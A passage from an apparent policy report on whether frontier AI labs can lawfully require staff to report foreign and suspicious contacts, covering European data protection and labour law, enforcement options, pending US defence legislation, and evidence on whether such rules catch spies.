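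Employees can disclose sensitive personal information in a contact report without being asked for it. If a male engineer reports that he has moved in with a Brazilian partner called Paulo, he has told the company his sexual orientation. Naming a friend from a mosque or an exile group can reveal an employee's religion or politics.

The Lithuanian case matters most here. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court found publishing declarations with partners' names was "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person", which made it special category processing. *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, from the law firm Matheson, reads the ruling as also covering information that may indirectly reveal any other special category.

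The extra protection applies even if the lab publishes nothing and only one security officer reads the report. A smaller audience makes the intrusion less serious, and the CJEU considered publication a much more serious intrusion than declaring interests to a body that checks them.

How far the ruling extends is less clear. Many surnames suggest an ethnic origin, and if that were enough for the ruling to apply, every office phone list would need an exception. A lab that collects reports of foreign contacts is in a weaker position than one that compiles a phone list, because it deliberately asks about people's backgrounds.

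The exceptions mostly don't fit a routine list of friends and partners. Explicit consent has the same weakness as ordinary consent, and the exception for legal claims applies only if there is an actual or likely dispute. Leaving out details could partly solve the problem. The court noted that published declarations could refer to "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without a name, and a lab's form could do the same. An engineer who faces blackmail should be able to write that someone threatened to reveal "something private" without saying what it was.

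### Impact assessment, deletion and access requests

The company must write an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. European regulators generally expect one if at least two warning signs are present, such as sensitive data, systematic monitoring, or people who can't easily refuse, including employees. A contact rule would normally require an assessment. It should cover the damage from a leak, since a foreign intelligence service could use stolen reports to work out which employees to approach and through which friends. If the risk remains high despite safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

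The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than the purpose requires but sets no deletion date. The two-year limit in the rule drafted for American labor law would be hard to defend in Europe for a report that led to no further action.

Employees can ask for a copy of their data, including a security officer's notes about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. The outsiders they report have the same right. A recruiter could use it to find out whether his target had reported him, especially as the answer should normally include the source of the data. The GDPR protects other people's rights when a company hands over copies, and German law lets companies withhold information that must stay secret because of someone else's overriding interests. The recruiter might infer even from a refusal that a file exists, so the lab should prepare a standard reply that doesn't confirm that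 one exists.

### Sending reports to the American parent

A Munich report counts as transferred to the United States if a security officer employed by the parent company opens it in San Francisco. The easiest legal route is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU approved in 2023 for American companies that sign up to it. The parent's registration must cover staff data. Without that registration, the two companies can sign the EU's standard contractual clauses and assess the risk that American authorities will obtain the data. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier transatlantic arrangements, so a lab using the framework would be wise to have those clauses ready.

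The parent company may not need a report even if it can lawfully receive it. A European security officer could handle most cases and send San Francisco a summary with codes in place of names, giving the names only if a similar approach occurred elsewhere. Forwarding the report to the FBI would be a separate disclosure and would need its own justification.

### Telling the people in the reports

A company that obtains someone's data from a third party must normally tell that person within a month what data it holds, why, for how long and where the data came from. If a lab required employees to report contacts broadly on the basis of nationality, it would have to write to its employees' friends to tell them they were in a security file.

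Suppose that 50 of the 400 people in covered roles at the hypothetical lab work in the EU, and that each report names one new outsider. If each person files 40 reports a year under the nationality trigger, it would require up to 2,000 notices a year. At 15 minutes each, the notices would take up to 500 hours, and they would also strain many friendships. The conduct trigger, at two reports per person a year, would require at most 100 notices and 25 hours of work.

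Under the GDPR, a company doesn't have to notify someone if doing so would make the purpose of the processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair it. This exception fits real recruiters well, since a letter would alert a suspected spy. The company must still protect that person's interests in other ways, for example by publishing a general notice about contact reports. Another exception covers disproportionate effort, but a regulator would have little sympathy for a lab that relied on it because it had to send 2,000 notices after asking employees to report too much.

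### Works councils and national employment rules

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries add their own rules on employee data through laws or collective agreements. GDPR.eu's *Art. 88 GDPR Processing in the context of employment* lists managing work and protecting the employer's property among the purposes these rules can cover. Because the rules can differ by country, a lab can't assume that a reporting requirement approved in Ireland will be lawful in Germany.

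In Germany, the staff of a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. The council must approve rules on employees' conduct, technical systems that can monitor them, and staff questionnaires. A contact rule with an online form could need approval on all three grounds. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. An employer that imposes the rule without this approval or a board decision generally can't enforce it against its staff.

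American companies have faced legal challenges in Germany over similar rules. In 2005 a regional labor court in Düsseldorf rejected Walmart's restrictions on romances between colleagues as a violation of employees' personal rights. In 2008 Germany's Federal Labor Court held that Honeywell's works council had a say over parts of its American parent's code of conduct, including the procedure for reporting violations. A duty to tell the company about a foreign partner raises both problems, because it reaches into employees' private relationships and requires a reporting procedure.

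A written agreement with the works council can settle who reads reports and when the company deletes them, but it can't waive the GDPR, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. In France, a company with at least 50 employees normally has to consult its staff committee and put rules enforced by discipline in its formal internal regulations. Ireland gives staff no comparable veto. In every EU country, the rule must also exempt reports that the Whistleblower Directive protects.

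### London and Zurich

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has changed it since. The British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) no longer contains Article 88, and British employers don't face German-style works councils. Since February 2026, they have been able to process data for certain "recognized" interests, including crime prevention, without weighing those interests against the individual's, as long as the processing is necessary. Obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power is a crime in Britain, so a report that someone approached an employee for them on a foreign power's behalf should qualify, but a list of an engineer's foreign friends probably wouldn't.

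Under Swiss law, a private company doesn't need a legal basis for every use of personal data, but it must justify any use that violates someone's personality rights. The Swiss employment code also allows employers to use data about an employee only if it concerns their suitability for the job or is needed to carry out the employment contract. A report that someone approached an employee to get the lab's secrets fits within that limit more easily than a report of a friendship.

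Labs face one legal risk in Zurich that they do not face in London. The Swiss criminal code forbids people in Switzerland from doing, on behalf of a foreign state, work reserved for the Swiss authorities, which can include gathering evidence. A lab that the FBI asks to interview staff in Zurich should get Swiss legal advice first.

### National security exemptions

Labs are mostly not exempt from EU data protection law, even though they describe the theft of their models as a national security threat. The GDPR excludes national security work, but the Court of Justice held in 2021 that this exclusion covers only processing by state authorities. EU countries may also restrict some data rights to protect national security, but they have to do so by law, and a company can't create such an exemption for itself.

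British law is more flexible. Its exemption applies where safeguarding national security requires it, and the wording doesn't limit this to public bodies. A London office might use the exemption to avoid alerting a suspected foreign agent, but it would have to justify doing so in that case and would still need a lawful basis for the report.

Swiss law lets a private company refuse an access request to protect its own overriding interests, provided it doesn't pass the data to third parties. Companies in the same group don't count as third parties, so the Zurich office could share a report with its parent and still refuse access. It would lose this protection if it sent the report to the FBI.

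### The 2026 amendments

Two EU packages would change the GDPR, but neither would resolve its conflict with a broad reporting rule. In late November 2026 the European Parliament approved one that would free companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register of their data processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026). The exemption excludes high-risk processing. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) notes that the member states' governments must still formally adopt the measures. The invented lab is too large to benefit, and a smaller lab's contact reports might well count as high-risk.

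The other package is the Digital Omnibus, on which those governments agreed a negotiating position on October 21. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes several changes that would affect contact reports:

- A company could treat an access request as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention". This might help against a recruiter who sends dozens of identical requests to do harm, but probably not against one who asks once.
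- Companies would have lighter duties to inform people in low-risk situations, which would hardly include a file on suspected spies.
- The EU would publish a single list of high-risk processing, which might settle whether a contact rule needs an impact assessment.
- A new article would clarify when coded data still count as personal. A coded report could fall outside the definition for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone, but a parent company that could ask Munich for the names probably wouldn't qualify.

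None of this is law yet. Negotiations will begin once the Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### A dinner in Munich

In this invented example, an engineer in a covered role at a lab has dinner with an officer from a foreign consulate in Munich on Wednesday, March 3, 2027. The officer brings his husband and complains about his own government. Over dessert he asks how the engineer's team shortens its training runs, and offers to pay for her to visit his country. She reports the conversation on March 8, within the three working days the rule allows.

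She has to report it because of his question and his offer. She would not have had to report the dinner alone unless the lab had adopted the optional clause on continuing private contact with foreign officials.

| Detail | May the lab record it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her name, the date and the place | Yes | The security officer may need to ask her more |
| The consular officer's name and post | Yes | The lab can check whether he has approached others |
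| His question and the offered trip | Yes, in her own words | They are the reason for the report |
| His husband's name | No | It would reveal both men's sexual orientation |
| His complaints about his government | No | They are political opinions and could endanger him if they leaked |
| Her private messages with him | No, not routinely | Her description is enough for a first review |
| The security officer's assessment | Yes, dated and marked as opinion | It explains the decision, but shouldn't call him a spy without evidence |

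The Munich security officer and one deputy may read the report. The data protection officer can inspect it to check that they followed the rules. The engineer's manager doesn't see it, and the works council receives only yearly totals. The San Francisco office gets a coded summary unless staff there have reported the same man. If the approach looks serious, the company can contact Germany's domestic intelligence service, since German law lets private companies pass on data to avert threats to state security.

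The lab normally has until April 8 to tell the consular officer that it holds his data. It can postpone the notice if telling him would spoil the inquiry, but it should write down why and review the decision regularly.

The lab would have to set the deletion dates itself, ideally in its agreement with the works council. If the security officer concludes the question was harmless, the lab should delete the report by April 8 and keep only an anonymous count. If the approach looks suspicious but nothing more happens, the lab could delete both names by March 8, 2028. If an investigation or court case is still open on that date, the lab can keep the relevant parts of the report until the case ends, checking every six months whether it still needs them.

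## Enforcing the rule without security clearances

A lab can lawfully require employees to report foreign and suspicious contacts but still have little leverage over someone who ignores the rule, because it can't withdraw security clearances or prosecute false statements as the government can.

### What each side can take away

An agency can suspend or revoke the clearance of someone who hides a contact that Directive 3 requires them to report. An engineer who loses her clearance usually loses her job too, and no other contractor can put her on classified work. She is also unlikely to overturn the decision in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the merits of a clearance decision, and lower courts have applied similar reasoning to lawsuits.

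Lying can also bring up to five years in prison if the false statement is knowing, material and made in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement doesn't have to go directly to an official. Esmail Yermian, who worked for a defense contractor, lied on a security questionnaire that he gave to his employer, which passed it on to the Defense Department. He said he hadn't known that the government would see it, but in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that this was no defense.

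An uncleared employee who lies to a lab about a purely private matter doesn't commit this offense. Ding signed a false statement for Google's investigator, but prosecutors charged him with stealing the files, not with lying to Google. If the lab calls in the FBI and the employee lies to an agent, the offense can apply.

Being fired from a frontier lab can cost an employee millions of dollars in stock, but a good researcher can often find another job quickly, and the next employer may never learn why she left. An employee on a work visa risks more, because he usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor or another way to stay in the country. Dismissal therefore falls hardest on foreign staff on work visas, even under a rule that ignores nationality.

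### At-will employment and its limits

Employment in California is at will, with four main exceptions, so a lab there can dismiss an engineer for hiding a contact without proving that the contact did harm or that she meant to deceive anyone.

Two of them are the bans on discrimination and retaliation described earlier. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation in many cases if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint. The employer can rebut the presumption, but a lab that dismisses a safety researcher for a late contact report within that period should expect to explain the timing.

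The courts also forbid dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone for refusing to break the law, but this exception is narrow. Daniel Foley told his company that the FBI was investigating his new boss for embezzling from a previous employer, and the company fired him. In 1988 the California Supreme Court held that his report served only the company's private interest, so he had no public policy claim. California law now protects employees who report lawbreaking to a supervisor, but a suspicious contact, such as an odd question over dinner, may not involve any lawbreaking. A lab that wants employees to report such contacts should promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest report.

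The last exception is contract, and the court let Foley argue that his employer had implicitly promised to dismiss people only for good cause. A detailed disciplinary procedure can look like such a promise, so lawyers usually add a disclaimer that employment remains at will and that the company may skip steps. Applied to an amnesty, that disclaimer would defeat its purpose, because employees won't rely on a promise the company can ignore. The lab could make the amnesty binding and keep its discretion over everything else.

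Most other countries have no at-will default and require employers to have a reason for dismissing someone. In all but the smallest German workplaces, an employer can dismiss someone with six months' service only for reasons of conduct, personal capacity or business need. The employer must usually give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct, and must consult the works council, if there is one, before every dismissal. British employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, or after six months from January 2027. Switzerland is closer to California, though a court can award up to six months' pay for an abusive dismissal. A lab could therefore dismiss an engineer in San Francisco the same day for forgetting to report contact with a consular officer, but would probably have to give an engineer in Munich a written warning first.

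### Access, roles, stock and lawsuits

Removing access is the quickest sanction and the most closely tied to the risk. A lab can take minutes to suspend an engineer's permission to read model weights, keep paying her, and restore the permission if it finds nothing wrong. It must still avoid discrimination and retaliation. A suspension with no end date may amount to dismissal, because a researcher who can't run experiments can't do her job. California law can treat a resignation as a firing if conditions became so intolerable that a reasonable person would resign.

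The lab can also move the employee to less sensitive work. If she is on an H-1B visa, a material change in duties may require a new filing with the immigration authorities, so the lab should check before announcing the move.

Unvested stock gives a lab the most financial leverage over employees, because they normally lose it when the job ends. The California Supreme Court upheld such a forfeiture in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), since the employee had left before earning the shares. Taking back vested shares is much harder, and a lab can pause vesting during an inquiry only if the grant agreement allows it. The threat of losing stock also gives an employee who is waiting for it to vest, as prosecutors say Alfozan was, a strong reason to hide anything that might get him dismissed before then.

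Suing an employee for not reporting a contact would rarely be worthwhile, because the lab would have to prove what it lost as a result. A California court would probably reject a fixed penalty, such as $100,000 per unreported contact, as unreasonable, and the lab generally couldn't deduct the penalty from wages. The lab has a better claim to bribes. Under the state's Labor Code, anything employees acquire because of their employment, apart from their pay, belongs to the employer. If an engineer took a watch or a consulting fee in return for secrets, the lab could use this rule to demand it.

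### Whether to dismiss people who stay silent

The case for dismissing employees who conceal contacts is that, without a serious penalty, reporting is optional in practice. Employees are busy, and reporting a friendly stranger is awkward. They will take the rule less seriously if they all know that a colleague hid a paid consulting arrangement and kept his job. Dismissal for concealment also lets a lab remove someone whose explanations keep changing without first having to prove theft, which may take months.

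The case against dismissing employees for late reports is that it discourages them from reporting at all and gives recruiters leverage over them. Suppose a stranger asks an engineer about training methods, she gives a vague answer, and she only realizes a month later that she should have reported him. If she would be fired for reporting late, she will say nothing. The stranger can then threaten to tell the lab about their first meeting unless she agrees to a second.

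Some invented figures illustrate the incentives. Suppose the engineer would lose $1 million in unvested stock if the lab dismissed her, and she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will discover the contact. Silence then has an expected cost of $50,000. If a late report means certain dismissal, reporting costs her $1 million, so she stays silent. If it means a reminder and an uncomfortable interview, she is better off reporting. An employee with the same stock whom a foreign service pays $300,000 would be deterred by the loss only if he thought the chance of discovery was above 30 percent, leaving aside the risk of prison. The threat of dismissal therefore frightens the honest engineer more than the paid employee, though this example does not show whether any sanction would help to expose him.

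Automatic dismissal would also remove too many staff. At the invented lab described earlier, 120 of the 800 reports in a year arrived late. If each came from a different person, dismissing everyone who reported late would remove 30 percent of the staff in covered roles.

A lab therefore needs to treat late reporting differently from lying. It can use the same cutoff as the government's guidelines for judging clearance holders, under which correcting an omission promptly and in good faith counts in someone's favor if they do it before anyone confronts them with the facts.

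| Situation | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Late report, made before the employee learns of any inquiry | No penalty, however late; the security team records the date and explains the rule |
| Repeated late reports of similar contacts | A talk with the security team, then a written reminder |
| The lab discovers an unreported contact, and the employee answers questions honestly | A written warning; loss of access only if the contact sought secrets or access |
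| The employee lies in answer to a direct question, or hid a payment | Paid suspension of access during an investigation, then normally dismissal |
| The employee deliberately passed on secrets | Dismissal, and a report to the authorities where the law allows |

The amnesty in the first row covers late reporting but not theft. It should also protect someone who admits to saying slightly too much at a dinner, since the lab urgently needs to know what the other person learned. When the rule takes effect, the lab could give everyone 90 days to report older contacts on the same terms.

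Someone outside the security team should approve any warning or dismissal, after the employee has seen the evidence and responded to it. A suspension could end automatically after ten working days unless that person renews it. In Germany, the lab would have to make these steps consistent with its works council agreement. No employer can promise that prosecutors will honor its amnesty, and the lab should state this plainly in the rule.

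A disloyal employee could abuse the scheme by reporting his handler once he suspects the lab is about to find out. The lab could not then dismiss him for reporting late, but it would learn the handler's name and could still dismiss him for anything else he had done.

### Vetting help and defense contracts

The government could supply some of the leverage that labs lack, for example through the voluntary help with vetting under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026. If a federal agency asked the vetting questions, an employee who lied could face prosecution even without a clearance. But a check at hiring creates no duty to report later contacts, so the agency would have to ask again periodically.

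The memorandum also has a competing aim, which is to help defense and intelligence agencies adopt the most advanced models rapidly. It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing for this purpose (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Officials in a hurry to buy a model may not want to delay the contract over the supplier's personnel rules.

Purchasing rules are nevertheless the strongest existing tool. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to develop an AI security framework that addresses insider threats. The Pentagon must then apply the framework's practices to AI contractors by amending its procurement regulations or taking similar action. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits of these practices against how much they would slow AI development. The practices could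 include a contact-reporting duty, but the section doesn't mention one.

### S. 4656 and "covert affiliations"

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, would add a reporting clause to Pentagon contracts with frontier AI developers, including contracts already in force. Reportable incidents include a foreign adversary's attempts to obtain sensitive information about an AI system through "insider threats, compromised personnel, covert affiliations, or other deceptive means". The contractor would have to make an initial report within 72 hours of discovering such an attempt.

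Companies would have to report attempts even if they fail. For example, if a Chinese intelligence officer offered an engineer money for training methods and she refused, her company would still have to report the offer. The senators' letter to AI companies left out this case.

The bill doesn't define "covert affiliations," but a covert affiliation is reportable only if a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, uses it to seek access or information. Ding's secret post at a private Beijing startup might not qualify without evidence of a link to the Chinese state. Alfozan's alleged dealings with Saudi officials would qualify only if the Pentagon treated Saudi Arabia as an adversary.

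The deadline runs from discovery, which gives companies a reason not to ask employees about contacts. A company with a good contact-reporting rule would discover more approaches and have to send more reports to the Pentagon. The clause could also undercut an amnesty. An engineer who knows that her late report may reach the Pentagon within three days will be more reluctant to make it, even if her employer has promised not to punish her. The bill requires a description of the incident and the suspected means but doesn't expressly require the employee's name, so a lab could leave the name out of its initial report unless the Pentagon asked for it.

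### The provision Senator Banks described

In a television appearance summarized by Fox, Senator Jim Banks described bipartisan legislation "in the NDAA", the annual defense authorization act, that would make government AI contractors report potential insider threats. The summary gives no bill or section number, and two texts could fit his description.

A separate bill, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, is the closer match in substance. Banks and Gillibrand introduced it on September 29, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a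 company that did.

These contractors would have to describe their personnel vetting and insider-threat measures with every bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected espionage and disclose any acute national security risk within 72 hours. A lab that requires employees to report contacts would presumably describe that rule in its bids.

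The other candidate is a provision in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved 18 to 9 in June. The provision requires notification of attempts to steal or compromise AI models used by the Pentagon, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's summary of the bill mentions a central repository for incident reports but no duty on contractors to report insider threats. Banks may have been describing this provision in his own terms, or an addition he hoped to make. He joined Senator Adam Schiff in proposing an amendment on cooperation over AI security risks, but the Senate left it on the table without a vote when they submitted it, according to the Congressional Record.

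Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a weaker measure in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would have the Pentagon issue guidance to its AI contractors on vetting, monitoring and espionage, but contractors would not have to adopt any of it. There is no sign that the House adopted the amendment.

All these measures depend on a company wanting the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May, so contract terms may not reach every frontier lab. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover developers without defense contracts. They would have seven days to report incidents such as the theft of model weights to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The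 bill's list of incidents doesn't include failed attempts to recruit an employee.

### The White House review

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, may recommend a wider reporting duty. Under its proposed charter, according to Hindustan Times, it would examine whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. It has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027.

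Clayton has called incident reporting a central priority, but his example was a software incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing (MeriTalk, 2026). A notification law written with such incidents in mind could easily omit an engineer's conversation with a stranger. In his October letter to the defense secretary and the White House budget director, Banks asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the labs already have, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The answers could show whether any lab already requires contact reports.

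### Whether any of this would bind employees

| Measure | Status | Who would have to act | Duty on employees to report contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 11 | In force since June 2026 | Federal agencies; companies may accept help | None |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1513 | Law | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors | None, unless the Pentagon's rules add one |
| S. 4656 | Introduced June 2026 | Pentagon contractors | None |
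| S. 5601 | Introduced September 2026 | Large Pentagon contractors | None |
| Jackson amendment | Offered June 2026 | The Pentagon; contractors may follow its guidance | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | Developers of designated models | None |

*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the proposal that comes closest to addressing individual staff. The House subcommittee draft would give Pentagon and contractor personnel a way to report AI failures and vulnerabilities, but it does not cover foreign contacts.

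A company under pressure to report may pass that pressure on to its staff. If S. 4656 became law, a contractor would have good reason to require employees to report suspicious approaches, but the penalty for not reporting would still be dismissal.

Congress or the Pentagon could go further by requiring contractors to collect signed contact reports from staff in covered roles and make them available to the government. The government already requires this for cleared staff, and Yermian's case suggests that lying in such a report could be a crime even if the employee gave it only to the company. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court let the government ask contractor staff without clearances about drug treatment in background checks, rejecting a privacy challenge by scientists and engineers at a NASA laboratory. Asking about a stranger's offer of money would be less intrusive, though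 requiring employees to report every foreign friendship might not be.

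## Whether the rule can catch people who do not report

The most obvious objection to a contact-reporting duty is that spies will ignore it. An engineer who takes a foreign service's money has already accepted the risk of prison, so a company rule won't deter him. Nearly everyone who does report is honest, and honest people carry the whole burden of the rule. The rule could even help a spy, whose handler might tell him to report a few harmless dinners so that the security team thinks he is careful.

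Security agencies have made a similar mistake with lie-detector tests for staff with access to secrets. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found a widespread belief in these agencies that anyone who passed was "cleared" of suspicion, although passing proved very little. Delaney and colleagues also cite Anthropic's statement of February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security investment than it had made so far.

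Supporters of the duty answer that loyal colleagues may report the same recruiter, an early report may end a relationship before it compromises anyone, proof that someone failed to report a contact gives the lab grounds to act, and the duty may deter people. There is no known comparison of companies with and without such a rule, so all four arguments rely on indirect evidence or on reasoning.

### Volunteers and recruits

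A rule about suspicious approaches applies only when someone makes an approach, but many spies offer their services themselves. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses. Herbig wrote it from public sources for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office. The table counts those whose route into spying is known.

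| When they began | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Recruited by family or friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |

In the latest period, 59 percent volunteered and only 24 percent were recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A volunteer has no approach to report, and there is no recruiter whom a loyal colleague might have turned down and reported. Recruitment by family or friends may also go unreported, because few people would think of a brother's request as a suspicious approach. The sample rule covers only outsiders, so it doesn't apply if the friend works at the same lab.

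These figures may not carry over to AI labs. Most of the people in the study worked for the government, and some were leakers or had broken export laws. The study also leaves out anyone who was never caught. An intelligence service probably hides its recruits better than amateurs hide themselves, so the true share of recruits could be higher than the study found.

Several clearance holders concealed their contacts for years. Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman with a Secret clearance, began emailing a jihadist website in London around October 2000. Prosecutors said he sent its publishers the plan for his battle group's voyage to the Persian Gulf. He left the Navy with an honorable discharge in 2002, and the authorities found him only through leads from two other terrorism arrests. They arrested him in 2007, and a court sentenced him to ten years for disclosing classified information. John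 Walker, a Navy radioman who handled codes, betrayed secrets for 20 years before his capture in 1985.

A spy can also use approved contacts as cover. Aldrich Ames of the CIA volunteered to the Soviets during an embassy visit he made as part of his counterintelligence duties, according to The Moscow Times' *A New Style of Turncoat*. A truthful report of that visit would have looked like ordinary work. A lab's rule can likewise miss spying by employees who negotiate with foreign ministries, because it exempts business that the company has approved.

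### Colleagues who turn the recruiter down

A recruiter who wants one engineer may have to approach several. Suppose a stranger approaches 19 people at the invented lab, and one agrees to help him while 18 refuse. If each of the 18 independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 percent. If each has a 60 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is less than one in ten million.

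| Loyal people approached | Chance of at least one report if each reports with probability 0.1 | The same with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 7 | 52% | 99.8% |
| 18 | 85% | over 99.9% |

A rule that most employees ignore could still expose a recruiter who contacts many of them, such as one who sends the same message to a whole research team. To catch a recruiter who approaches only two loyal employees, the lab would need most of its staff to report.

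The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one person's silence does not make another's more likely. That is doubtful for people who had the same training and heard about the same colleague's dismissal. The recruiter's skill also affects how likely each of his targets is to report him. Suppose that half of all recruiters are clumsy and each target reports them with probability 0.2, while the other half are skilled enough that nobody suspects or reports them. The average probability is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one report from 18 people falls from 85 percent to 49 percent.

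Even a prompt report identifies only the recruiter. The lab still has to find the employee who agreed to help, for example by asking the rest of the team whether the same recruiter has contacted them. By then, that employee may have handed over what they know.

The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 are invented, and the research gives no figure to replace them. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) examines the separate duty of cleared staff to report on each other. It draws on interviews with security and management staff in 20 government agencies and focus groups with supervisors and employees, and concludes that "very few reports are made" despite the formal requirement. Managers said people reported most often on themselves, less often on subordinates and least often on coworkers.

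This is mildly encouraging for a contact rule, because an engineer who reports a stranger's offer doesn't have to inform on a colleague. The focus groups also said they would report a serious threat but were confused about gray areas. ODNI's *Personnel Security* page briefly lists serious behaviors that require "little or no speculation", much as the sample rule does for a lab. Experts interviewed for a 2019 PERSEREC study recommended clearer policies and scenario-based training. Some thought people underreported partly because too few were held accountable.

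### Stopping a relationship early

Recruitment can be gradual. A consultant pays an engineer $500 for general advice, then asks for something slightly confidential, and by the third request she is afraid to tell anyone about the first. If she reports the $500, the security team can warn her, and the consultant can no longer use the payment against her. The rule can therefore help people who are still undecided or don't yet realize what is happening, who far outnumber committed spies.

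There is little direct evidence on whether the rule can catch people who do not report. Wood and Marshall-Mies quote Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, who said from prison that if a colleague had told his supervisor he was struggling, it would have been "enough to stop the process, at least for a while." But he had an interest in sharing the blame, and he was talking about personal problems rather than a recruiter. Herbig found that, among offenders who began after 1990, the authorities intercepted 28 percent before they passed on anything. This shows that spies can be stopped early, but not that contact reports helped.

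The argument also depends on the amnesty for late reports, since the engineer must feel safe admitting to the $500. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators whether employees who think someone is targeting them have a confidential way to report it.

### What a proven omission is worth

If an engineer has opened files he had no reason to read, a hidden payment from a foreign company makes an innocent explanation less likely. Hiding the payment also lets the lab act before it can prove theft. This answer follows mostly from logic and has two limits.

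Honest people leave things out too. At the invented lab, 15 percent of reports arrive late, so at any moment some loyal employees have an unreported contact.

The choice of trigger also limits what the rule can catch. Under a broad nationality trigger, the lab could easily prove that someone had failed to report a foreign friend, but the omission would hardly matter because so many others would have done the same. An omission under a conduct trigger is more significant but harder to prove, because the lab must show that the friend asked for secrets or offered something. The duty to declare outside positions is the easiest part of the sample rule to check, since a company directorship usually leaves a record.

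### Checks that don't depend on the employee

A lab can discover an omission only if it learns of the contact some other way. In this table, the entries on registries and travel are based on reasoning, while research supports parts of the other two.

| Check | What it could expose | Innocent people it would flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registries | An undeclared directorship or shareholding | Namesakes, and owners of dormant family firms | Job offers, cash, and shares in a relative's name |
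| Travel and login locations | An undeclared stay abroad | People on holiday or visiting parents | Meetings close to home or online |
| Colleagues | Odd requests, or documents leaving the building | Unpopular staff, and anyone a colleague distrusts because of their origin | Anything done in private |
| Access logs | Someone reading files unrelated to their job | People who have changed teams or are helping another one | Secrets from the person's own project |

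Comparing badge records with login locations could have exposed the colleague who scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China. Checks of registries and travel records would flag immigrants more often than other staff, so a lab that uses these checks should include them in its audit for uneven enforcement.

Colleagues have caught some spies and missed others. A coworker saw Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building one Friday and get into a car with his wife. The coworker reported him, which led to his arrest. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of Walker's ring, saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. Wood and Marshall-Mies describe both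 cases, and in each the colleagues saw what the man did with documents but did not know about a foreign contact.

The best evidence on access logs comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system Google has used since 2018. The system compares an employee's role, team, projects and meetings with the people who normally use a file, and gives a high score when the match is unlikely. The researchers tested it by mixing simulated attacks into real activity at a company with more than 100,000 employees. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15 simulated attackers.

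Ten investigations a day would be about 2,500 in a working year, nearly all of innocent people. The system also can't flag an employee who misuses files relevant to his own work, which is how an AI researcher would probably steal his team's training method. The paper doesn't mention Ding, but he uploaded files for months while the system was running.

### How false alarms outnumber spies

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few of the people checked are guilty. The Cato Institute (2021) identified 1,485 spies who operated against government or private targets on US soil between 1990 and 2019. That is about 50 a year in a country with well over 100 million workers. The number who escaped notice is unknown. Frontier labs are more likely targets than most employers, but spies are surely a small minority there too.

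The chance that a flagged person is really hiding something follows from Bayes' rule:

chance = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of people who are hiding something (the base rate), s is the share of those people the check flags, and f is the share of innocent people it flags.

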